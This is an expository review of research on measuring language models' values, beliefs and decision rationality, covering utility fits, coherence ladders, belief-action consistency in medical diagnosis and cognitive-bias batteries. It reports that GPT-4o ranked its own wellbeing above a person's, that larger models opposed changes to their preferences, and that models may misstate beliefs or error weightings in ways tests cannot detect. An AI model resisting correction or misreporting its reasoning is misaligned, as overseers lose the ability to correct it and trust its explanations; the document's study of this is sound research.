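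Mazeika and colleagues found the alarming values by comparing quantities. For each country, they fitted a curve *u* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *u* is utility and *N* is a number of lives, then found the numbers at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a similar comparison, ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist's. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences.

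The direction of these preferences is more certain than their size. If two curves both have *a* = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between their values of *b* gives an exchange rate of ten to one, but a gap of 0.8 gives only five to one. Amounts that models state directly can be unreliable too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put prices on a person's preferences. If she would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' answers did not fit a single utility function.

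Choices also depend on beliefs. A model might prefer the news that a patient in Pakistan was saved because it assumes that an American would probably have received treatment anyway. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred, which invites such inferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this problem in medical diagnosis by asking the model separately for the probability of illness. Someone who diagnoses an illness at a probability of 20%, rather than declaring the patient healthy, must regard a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. At 50%, the same diagnosis implies only that a missed case is at least as bad as a false alarm.

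### Why a utility function is cheap

Philosophers often object that it is too easy to find a utility function that fits a set of choices. Any finite set of choices without cycles fits some utility function, because we can number the options from worst to best. Even a cycle will fit if we describe the options finely enough, so that "an apple when the alternative was a pear" and "an apple when the alternative was a plum" count as different things. As Andrews notes, many utility functions can fit the same finite data. These functions may make different predictions about every choice outside the data.

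This objection does not refute the results above. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a fit that uses only two numbers per outcome and predicts unseen pairs reflects a real regularity. But the regularity need not be a value. A model that always picked the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would make choices without cycles, and a utility function would predict them almost perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little across seven languages, which is evidence against a rule that shallow. However, their held-back pairs were new combinations of outcomes that already had utilities, so predicting them doesn't tell us how a model would value a new outcome, such as receiving a leaky kayak instead of a sound one.

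Models can also look much less consistent under a demanding test. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) gave 39 models 161 rounds of constrained choices among answers to five moral questions. Seror then compared each model's consistency with that of random choosers given the same options. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Seror cautions that even the consistent answers may imitate moral discourse without any principle behind them.

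### One hundred ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether preferences extend to altered versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A to B when A is improved. If it instead prefers B to the improved A, but the improved A to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The original and its six variants form a *ladder*. A ladder about a recession, for instance, would run from the deepest slump to the mildest. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. They ran each pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

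Comparing one ladder with one statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if the win rate never falls as the statement improves. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth were 0.48. Each model produces 3,000 curves. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

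| Model | Pass, no reasoning | Pass, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

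Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models. The smallest, Nano, gained the most and did better with reasoning than either larger model did without it. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. When the models reasoned, Ajayi and colleagues capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and at 3,000 for the others.

Larger models did not clearly do better. Mini beat GPT-5.4 Standard in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model without a reasoning mode, passed 60.0% of its curves, slightly more than Standard did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent and that earlier work overstated how coherent their values are.

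### How a sensible chooser could fail

A falling win rate is a much smaller fault than a cycle. A model fails if it chooses one version over the comparison statement in all 20 trials but chooses a better version in only 19, even though it clearly prefers both versions to that statement.

Random variation could cause many such dips. If the passing curve above gave a model's true probabilities of choosing each version, and the 20 trials were independent, the measured curve would pass less than half the time. This is because each of its six steps would have a roughly 7% to 19% chance of appearing to go down. Smaller steps are even more likely to appear reversed. If the true probabilities for two neighbouring versions are 0.50 and 0.55, the better one will have the lower measured win rate about 32% of the time.

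Setting the temperature to zero should have removed much of this variation, but not the effects of wording. Each version has only one wording, so an awkward phrase will affect all 20 trials alike. Potash's method of asking for each probability in three wordings would help separate these effects from real conflicts.

Small differences in value are another likely cause. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models could identify the better versions. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed. That accuracy rules out confusion about the order, but it doesn't show that the steps were large. Almost anyone would take $101 over $100, but the extra dollar hardly affects whether they would rather have the money or a concert ticket. In a close choice, a slight effect of wording or position could easily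 outweigh such a small difference.

The number of failures that arose in these ways is unknown. Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would help, but report no results for either. One simulates each curve repeatedly to see whether chance could explain its dips, and the other counts only dips too large for sampling error. They argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas average pass rates without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. That argument is weak because noise causes the most failures where the steps are small, and step size may differ between subjects. The subjects also contain few ladders, with four for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

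### Trends, and curves that never move

The models do better on the less strict measures. Across all 16 configurations tested, 77% of curves had a significant upward trend, while only 59.5% passed the strict test. The best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. The 93% figure slightly overstates the models' performance, because a curve that falls steadily as the statement improves also gets a perfect score. The trend test makes trends look more significant than they are, because it treats 20 nearly identical answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

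Ajayi and colleagues also tested how well they could predict a model's choices. They fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs on each ladder, using only a version's place on the ladder and the statement it was paired with, and predicted the choices in the other 20%. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.66 when the researchers shuffled the places. Knowing how good a version is therefore helps predict whether a model will choose it in new pairings on the same ladder. The researchers didn't test the formula on ladders it hadn't been fitted to.

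The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that always chooses the comparison statement, however much the other option improves, produces a flat curve and passes. Flat curves may be reasonable, since no improvement to a kayak should make it preferable to saving a child, but we can't tell from them whether the model responds to improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate in the study and the lowest share of significant trends. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without a significant rise. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training passed just 10.1% of the time, although 87% of its curves had a significant upward trend. Even the hypothetical model that chooses alphabetically would pass whenever all seven versions began with the same words.

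The pass rates therefore reflect both steadiness and insensitivity. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all six models in the table, including the five whose pass rates rose. Some of that rise may have come from firmer choices that no longer varied with the quality of the statement.

### A language model as the judge of the ladders

The test also depends on the versions in each ladder being in the right order. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision, then GPT-5.5 checked all 146 candidates. It chose between versions in pairs, ranked all seven at once, and judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine ladders passed the last check outright, and 22 failed. The check was lenient because the other 115, which were inconclusive, stayed in unless they failed another check.

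Some steps may therefore change more than they should. If a version with a milder recession also described a longer one, a lower win rate could be sensible. The checks also favour ladders that a language model finds easy to rank, and people might order some of them differently. This affects claims about good values more than the charge of inconsistency, because the tested models themselves agreed with the order in 91% to 99% of direct comparisons. But agreement on the order can't show that a step left everything else unchanged. Using the ladders to train models, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest, would require better evidence, since training would reward whatever ordering the judge had approved.

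### Scale and real tasks

The results on size and those of Mazeika and colleagues can both hold, because the studies measure different things. A model can rank very different outcomes without cycles and still respond unevenly to small improvements in one of them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also tested scale, using choices that had a consequence. Each of their 20 models chose between two questions and then had to answer the one it chose.

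More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. When the models chose between professional tasks, the correlation among those without strong position bias was only −0.25. Some of the apparent gain from scale is therefore a decline in position bias. That decline is useful, but it is weak evidence that values emerge as models grow.

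Wang and colleagues also found preferences that could matter when a model chooses its own work. Models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They preferred questions written to elicit the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write about anything. These results help predict which task a model will choose from similar pairs, but they don't show how well it will do a task assigned by someone else.

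### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities predict the quality of a model's work. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version, the promised outcome was high in that model's own ranking, such as saving a large number of people from a favoured country, and in the other it was low. A panel of three other models then compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

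Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written with an added instruction to work hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without it. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and on the essay task, neither did reasoning.

GPT-4o's exchange rates are therefore a poor basis for predicting that it would write a worse report for an American hospital than for a Japanese one. But the promised outcome did matter when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this effect may reflect safety training rather than the fitted rankings. The promises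 were also hypothetical, and a model might behave differently when its actions have real consequences.

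## Agreement between stated beliefs and actions

Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked outcomes consistently but worked no harder for the ones they preferred. A model's decisions can similarly fail to reflect the probabilities it states. Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient a probability of heart disease and also recommends whether to treat. Its probabilities could obey the laws of probability while its recommendations followed a simple rule, such as treating everyone over 60. The model would pass tests of coherence and of consistent choice even though it didn't base its recommendations on its probabilities.

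Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two conditions that a stated belief should meet if it is to explain a decision:

- *Sufficiency*: the stated belief contains all the information about the outcome that the action reveals.
- *Action-guidance*: the actions shift systematically as the stated belief rises or falls.

One of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief is that a model's output should depend on the belief. The conditions let a tester measure this dependence from outside the model.

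### Two hundred patients at 30%

Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of disease and sends half of them for treatment:

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for treatment | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Not sent | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated but fails the sufficiency condition, because the model's actions separate patients with a 40% risk from patients with a 20% risk, while its stated belief is 30% for both. Predicting illness from the stated belief alone gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Someone who also knows the action can predict 40% or 20% instead, which lowers the error by about 5%, to 0.20.

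A tester can detect this failure without knowing the model's utilities. A model that gives heavy weight to missed cases might treat everyone above 10%, and one that gives heavy weight to side effects might treat only those above 60%, but each would treat all 200 patients alike. A model that chooses partly at random might treat only some of them, but it would be no more likely to treat the ill ones. So whatever the model's utilities, treatment should be unrelated to illness among patients with the same stated probability.

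Action-guidance can also be tested without knowing the utilities. If *p* is the probability of illness, an action's expected utility is its utility for a healthy patient plus *p* × *d*, where *d* is how much higher its utility is for an ill patient. As *p* rises, the model should move towards actions with a higher *d*. The tester checks whether any values of *d* make the average *d* of the model's choices rise each time those choices change. Suppose the model treats 10% of patients, defers on 30% and sends 60% home when its stated probability of illness is 20%. At 40%, it treats 30%, defers on 40% and sends 30% home, and at 60% it returns to the original shares. No values of *d* make the average rise at both steps, because the second step reverses the first.

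Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for a broad class of near-rational agents, who favour actions with higher expected utility but may choose noisily or stick to a default. Conversely, they prove that if the data meet both conditions, the data could have come from an agent of roughly this kind who really held the stated beliefs.

The proofs assume that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, any pattern of choices could be explained by a preference for making those choices. But with it, a preference can look like a hidden belief in the sufficiency test. Suppose a model gives old and young patients the same 30% probability of illness but prefers to treat the old because they recover more slowly. If older patients are ill more often, the model will fail the test even if it has no information that age raises the risk.

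### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The heart and diabetes cases came from real health data, and a paediatric expert had built the statistical models behind the other two. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, the researchers asked it whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They turned its answers into one of three actions: diagnosing illness, diagnosing no illness or deferring. Using separate conversations prevents the model from fitting its decision to a probability it has just written, which is a known problem in studies of people.

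These answers are actions only in a loose sense. In the prompt, "yes" meant that the patient was likely to have the condition, so the study partly compares two ways of reporting a belief. Agreement may be harder to achieve when a decision has negative consequences.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers predicted illness from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the mean squared error. An asterisk marks a reduction whose 95% confidence interval is above zero.

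| Model | Heart | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9* | 6.9* | 1.9* | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4* | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4* | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6* | 11.1* | 5.0 | 30.1* | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the gap as small for the strongest models. GPT-5's average of 4.9% with high reasoning is about the same as in the invented example, where the treated patients were twice as likely to be ill as the others. A gap of this size is a modest loss for overall prediction but could matter a good deal to a patient. The gap also varies widely between tasks. To match DeepSeek's 22.4% on heart disease, the illness rates in the example would have to be about 52% for treated patients and 8% for the others.

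The researchers also estimated *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the action reveals about illness once the stated probability is known. It was above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task, though in half of them the action did not clearly improve the predictions. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the dependence, because recalibration gives all patients with a stated probability of 30% the same new number and so can't distinguish between them.

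The models did better on action-guidance. When the researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, choices moved clearly in one direction across the groups in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the action-guidance condition. Choices followed stated probabilities most strongly for Llama on colic, but even there the choices revealed information that the probabilities lacked. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily obey the law of total probability, which coherence requires.

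### Hidden knowledge or noise

Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure of sufficiency as a sign that a rational agent must "know more than they say", but noise could produce the same result. When they repeated a probability question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's underlying credence is 40% for one patient and 20% for another, but because of random variation it states 30% for both. Its decisions in a separate conversation would still tend to distinguish the two patients, even though the model was not systematically leaving anything out.

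Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects with some noise. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case, three for a probability judgment and 13 for a decision. They drew 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, a party game in which players try to identify a secret werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They inferred one number per case from the probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

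For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated percentage was nearly as useful as the other answers combined, achieving more than 90% of their above-chance predictive performance in the best models. This is good evidence that these models' stated numbers are closely related to their decisions.

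Smolin and Wilder found little remaining connection between decisions and outcomes in capable models after accounting for the models' inferred beliefs, with violations below 5% on their scale. This does not show that the stated numbers are sufficient, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the beliefs from all 16 answers, including the decisions they were testing. A belief inferred partly from a decision can more easily account for that decision.

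The reasoning that a model writes before answering also changes its belief. Smolin and Wilder found that, in two models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in this reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. Testing beliefs and actions in separate conversations can therefore understate how well they agree within a single conversation.

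### A false report that passes

Suppose a model always states half its real credence, so it states 30% when its credence is 60%. It treats patients when its real credence is above 50%. Its stated numbers distinguish the same patients as its credences do, and it treats more patients as those numbers rise, so it passes both tests. An honest model whose real credences equalled those stated numbers, and which treated patients above 25%, would behave identically. The tests can't detect any distortion that keeps credences distinct and in the same order.

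Yamin and colleagues accept that a pass on the tests is closer to a failure to disprove the stated belief than to proof of it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. The tests are more useful for showing that a reported belief can't be the whole basis of a decision.

A tester can learn more by specifying the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a probability threshold, as a statement of how much worse one error is than the other, and as a bet. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth accepting if the probability of winning is above one third. The model that halves its credences would start accepting at a stated probability of one sixth, which would expose the distortion unless it also adjusted its decisions. The strongest model came closest to the specified thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt framed the decision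 as a bet.

### One probability and one utility function

A tester can also leave out stated beliefs and check whether choices alone fit a single probability function and a single utility function. This is stricter than GARP, which requires only that choices fit some utility function over baskets. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) found the exact condition under which choices pass this stricter test for investors who dislike risk, meaning that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer.

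Suppose a model can buy "rain claims", which pay $1 if it rains tomorrow, and "dry claims", which pay $1 if it doesn't. It makes two purchases, and its information about the weather is the same both times:

| Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 20 rain, 10 dry |
| $3 | $0.30 | $0.60 | 2 rain, 4 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model could not have afforded the larger basket with $3. But no single probability of rain is consistent with both. In the first purchase, the model buys more rain claims than dry ones, even though rain claims cost twice as much. An extra dollar is worth no more to it in the rain, when it will receive $20, than on a dry day, when it will receive $10. Paying double therefore makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as a dry day, with a probability of at least two thirds.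 By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if the probability of rain is at most one third.

Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains that someone who buys more money for one state than for another must think the first state more likely or face a lower price for it. The general condition combines such comparisons by pairing larger payoffs with smaller ones, so that every state and every purchase appears equally often on each side. The unknown probabilities and the value of an extra dollar of budget cancel out. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Here the pairs are 20 rain with 10 dry, and 4 dry with 2 rain. The product is (0.60/0.30) × (0.60/0.30) = 4, so the purchases fail. Echenique and Saito prove that choices fit one probability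 function and one such utility function if and only if every balanced set of pairs passes.

A failure doesn't always show confused beliefs. If the model valued money differently depending on whether it rained, both purchases could be reasonable. A preference for known risks over unknown ones can also cause a failure.

Nobody appears to have applied the Echenique–Saito condition to a language model. Andrews, who proposes doing so and supplies a graded score, found no such tests as of August 2026. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) comes close, but it fits a particular formula for noisy choice to a model's answers, which the condition does not require. Buchanan and Foster stated each portfolio's return and risk in the prompt, so their tests did not require the model to form its own beliefs about them.

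The condition by itself does not test whether a model reports its beliefs truthfully. But Echenique also describes a version for known probabilities, which divides each price by the probability of its state. A tester could use the model's stated probabilities in this version. If the model gave rain a 40% probability, the first purchase alone would be inconsistent with that estimate, because the model bought more of the rain claim, which was more expensive relative to its probability (0.60/0.4 = 1.5, against 0.30/0.6 = 0.5).

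### When a doctor relies on the explanation

Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose risk is above 35%. The hospital's model recommends treating a patient, but when she asks why, it gives the risk as 30%, so she reasonably overrules it. In the example with 200 patients, however, those recommended for treatment had a 40% risk, so by her own standard she should have followed the recommendation. The explanation misled her even though the 30% estimate was perfectly calibrated.

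A model can also misreport how it weighs errors. In their follow-up study on the same four medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues asked models how bad a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral were relative to one another. Combined with the models' stated probabilities, these ratings matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Ratings inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. Some models also deferred so often that a simple rule would predict much of what they did. Even so, the models' stated ratings predicted their decisions poorly, and the models often exaggerated how heavily they weighed missed cases against false alarms.

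A mismatch between a model's stated beliefs and its actions makes errors harder to correct. If a model misses too many cases of an illness, its developers need to know whether it underestimates the risk or gives too little weight to the harm of missing a case. Better medical information would help only with the first problem, and developers who rely on the model's own explanation could choose the wrong remedy.

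One apparent solution is to put the model's stated probability into the decision prompt. When Yamin and colleagues did this, inferred costs matched 85% to 100% of decisions. The match improved partly because the decisions themselves changed. The models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly.

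## Bias experiments designed for people

Psychologists who study bias usually start from a particular mistake, rather than from a rule as tests of coherence and consistent choice do. They write a question that is likely to lead people into the mistake, then compare the usual answer with the one that is rational under the theory. Bini and colleagues sorted a language model's answers to such questions into rational, human-like and other. To do this, researchers need to know how people answer, which the original experiments established, and how a rational agent would answer, which is often disputed.

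### The same $1,500, won or lost

One test Bini and colleagues gave their models is a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work on prospect theory. In the first, you receive $1,000 and can either take another $500 for certain or accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and can either lose $500 for certain or accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

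| | You start with | Final amount if you play safe | Final amount if you gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as gains | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Described as losses | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

The two choices differ only in their description, or *frame*, but most people choose the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. According to prospect theory, this happens because each extra dollar matters less as a gain or a loss grows. The second $500 adds less pleasure to a gain than the first, which favours the certain $500, and less pain to a loss, which favours the gamble.

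Bini and colleagues coded choosing the safe option both times as rational, choosing the safe option and then the gamble as human-like, and any other pair of choices as "other". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B gave the rational pair in all 100.

This coding is stricter than expected utility theory. An agent who gambles both times also treats the two problems alike, but her answers are coded as "other". An agent who values every dollar equally is indifferent in both problems, because the gamble is worth $1,500 on average, the same as the sure option. She could therefore choose differently each time, as most people do, without violating any axiom. A small bonus for one of the options would remove the tie.

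Llama's perfect score is also ambiguous. The prompt listed the safe option as B in both problems, so a model that favoured the letter B would look rational. The other three models switched letters, so a preference for one letter can't explain their answers.

Filbry and colleagues found far fewer contradictions when related questions shared a conversation. These three models were given both problems in the same prompt, but they may have missed the equivalence because of its instructions, which were to treat the scenarios as completely separate and to give each choice before the explanation. That order left no room to work anything out first.

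### Linda the bank teller

The *conjunction fallacy* is a mistake about beliefs. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The question is whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

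Most people choose the second answer, that Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist. It can't be more probable than the first, that she is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5% of women who fit the description are bank tellers, and 90% of those are active feminists, the probabilities are 5% and 4.5%. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the answer that mentions feminism seems to fit her better.

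The four models that fell into two camps over the gambles all agreed about Linda. Each chose "bank teller" in all 100 runs.

### Opposite trends for beliefs and preferences

The difference between the two examples is typical of Bini and colleagues' results. Six of their sixteen questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk or delay, and ten concern beliefs. The table shows the number of questions on which each of the largest models mostly gave the answer named in the heading.

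| Model | Human-like on preferences (out of 6) | Rational on beliefs (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models gave rational answers to belief questions about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors did, but to preference questions about 23 points less often. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, their rate of rational answers was 24 points higher on belief questions and 33 points lower on preference questions. The comparison by size is less reliable because it treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scored higher on a general-knowledge exam.

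Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help it find the correct statistical answer. They didn't test either idea. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and the trends may not have continued.

Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. On the three questions about prospect theory, including the pair of gambles, adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility made no significant difference. Adding a summary of prospect theory to those questions, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information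 overload. Another possibility is that a detailed description of how people choose made the models more likely to choose that way.

### Larger batteries and newer models

Later studies use many thousands of questions rather than sixteen. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias. Each test has two versions of a management decision that differ only in the feature meant to cause the bias. To test for *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number, one version asks what percentage of a budget to allocate, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%.

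The most common form of the score is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions, divided by the larger answer. It is positive when the shift is in the same direction as people's. A model that answers 6 on a seven-point scale in one version and 3 in the other scores 0.5. A model that moves from 2 to 1 also scores 0.5, although it has shifted by only one point.

Every bias appeared in at least some models. Framing was among the strongest, with an average score of 0.41, and anchoring averaged 0.39. The models showed the opposite tendency from people on two biases. For instance, most models preferred change, while people tend to stick with existing arrangements.

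Malberg and colleagues also compared models by the average absolute value of their scores and found no clear link with general capability. This average is a poor measure of bias because noise also raises it. The tested models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while a program that picked its answers at random scored 0.54, even though its signed scores averaged zero.

All 20 of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, including some from 2025, on eight biases. They turned 220 scenarios written with psychologists into 27,500 prompts by varying the details and the amount of guidance. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small Qwen model.

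Models trained to reason before answering did much better on framing. The table compares three models with 32 billion parameters and adds three of the newest models in the study.

| Model | Biased answers on framing | Biased answers on all eight biases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40% | 31% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 18% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (reasoning) | 14% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 26% |
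| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 18% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 6% | 18% |

This fits Tak and colleagues' finding that reasoning modes make models follow the axioms of choice more often. It also suggests that the human-like answers to the pair of gambles may be partly due to a prompt that required the choice first. The scores make weak models look somewhat less biased than they are, because Knipper and colleagues counted answers unrelated to the question as unbiased.

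### Starting from the theory

*Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from what decision theory requires. Its benchmark, STEER, divides those requirements into 64 abilities, from arithmetic and Bayes' rule to transitive preferences and the choice of a best reply to an opponent. The researchers included only abilities that they could test with questions that have a correct answer. A language model generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of these abilities at several levels of difficulty, and the researchers checked a tenth by hand.

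Such a benchmark can reveal mistakes that people rarely make. In a game, for example, one move may be worse than another whatever the opponent does, and a model that chose the worse move would fail the test even if psychologists had never seen a person do so. But STEER partly overlaps with the bias batteries, because it also tests whether models avoid some well-known human errors, such as continuing with a bad investment because of the money already spent.

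The best of 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo, did very well on the easier abilities but no better than guessing on the hardest, including choosing a best reply. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters didn't reliably beat guessing at all. These results are from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark's design is now more interesting than the scores.

### Familiar questions, unfamiliar mistakes

The description of Linda has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, usually next to an explanation of the right answer, and Bini and colleagues used it almost word for word. A model that had only memorised the answer would pass, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that these models would apply the conjunction rule ("A and B" cannot be more probable than A) to a new case.

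Memorised text could produce the split between beliefs and preferences. Textbooks give the correct answer to a probability question, but when they discuss the pair of gambles, they mostly report what people choose. A model that reproduced both kinds of passage would look rational in its beliefs but humanlike in its preferences. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but this explanation is at least as simple as the one based on human feedback.

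One of Bini and colleagues' experiments avoids the problem by using freshly simulated data. The models looked at a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. Each value equalled a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to exaggerate the fraction and might forecast 30. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones were close to correct. This supports the claim that larger models had more rational beliefs, but only for forecasts of the next value. The larger models also exaggerated the fraction when they forecast five steps ahead.

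Changing the prompt can also alter the results considerably. In Knipper and colleagues' study, more detailed prompts reduced biased answers from 28% to 13% in tests of *availability*, the tendency to overrate risks that come easily to mind. They raised biased answers from 33% to 48% in tests of *overattribution*, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character. Some of the detailed prompts asked the model to be objective and accurate, so they tested whether it followed that request as well as whether it was biased.

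Rathkopf and Millière's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes two ways researchers can underestimate models by treating people as the standard. They may overlook an incidental feature of the test that stops a model from showing what it can do. The demand for an immediate choice may have been such a feature in the gambles. Researchers may also dismiss an effective method just because people don't use it.

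Tests designed for people can also miss errors. Few psychologists would check whether participants prefer any option labelled B, but this preference was one of the largest distortions in Buchanan and Foster's study of investment choices. The "other" category records some unexpected answers but doesn't explain them. On a question about one-in-a-thousand chances of winning or losing $5,000, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave answers coded as "other" in all 100 runs. A pattern this regular should have its own category.

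### When the coded answer is wrong

A cautious model that always takes a sure thing is rational in Bini and colleagues' pair of gambles, but Knipper and colleagues would call it biased. In Knipper and colleagues' example, the options are 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count taking the certain 100 as a mistake because the gamble is worth 150 on average.

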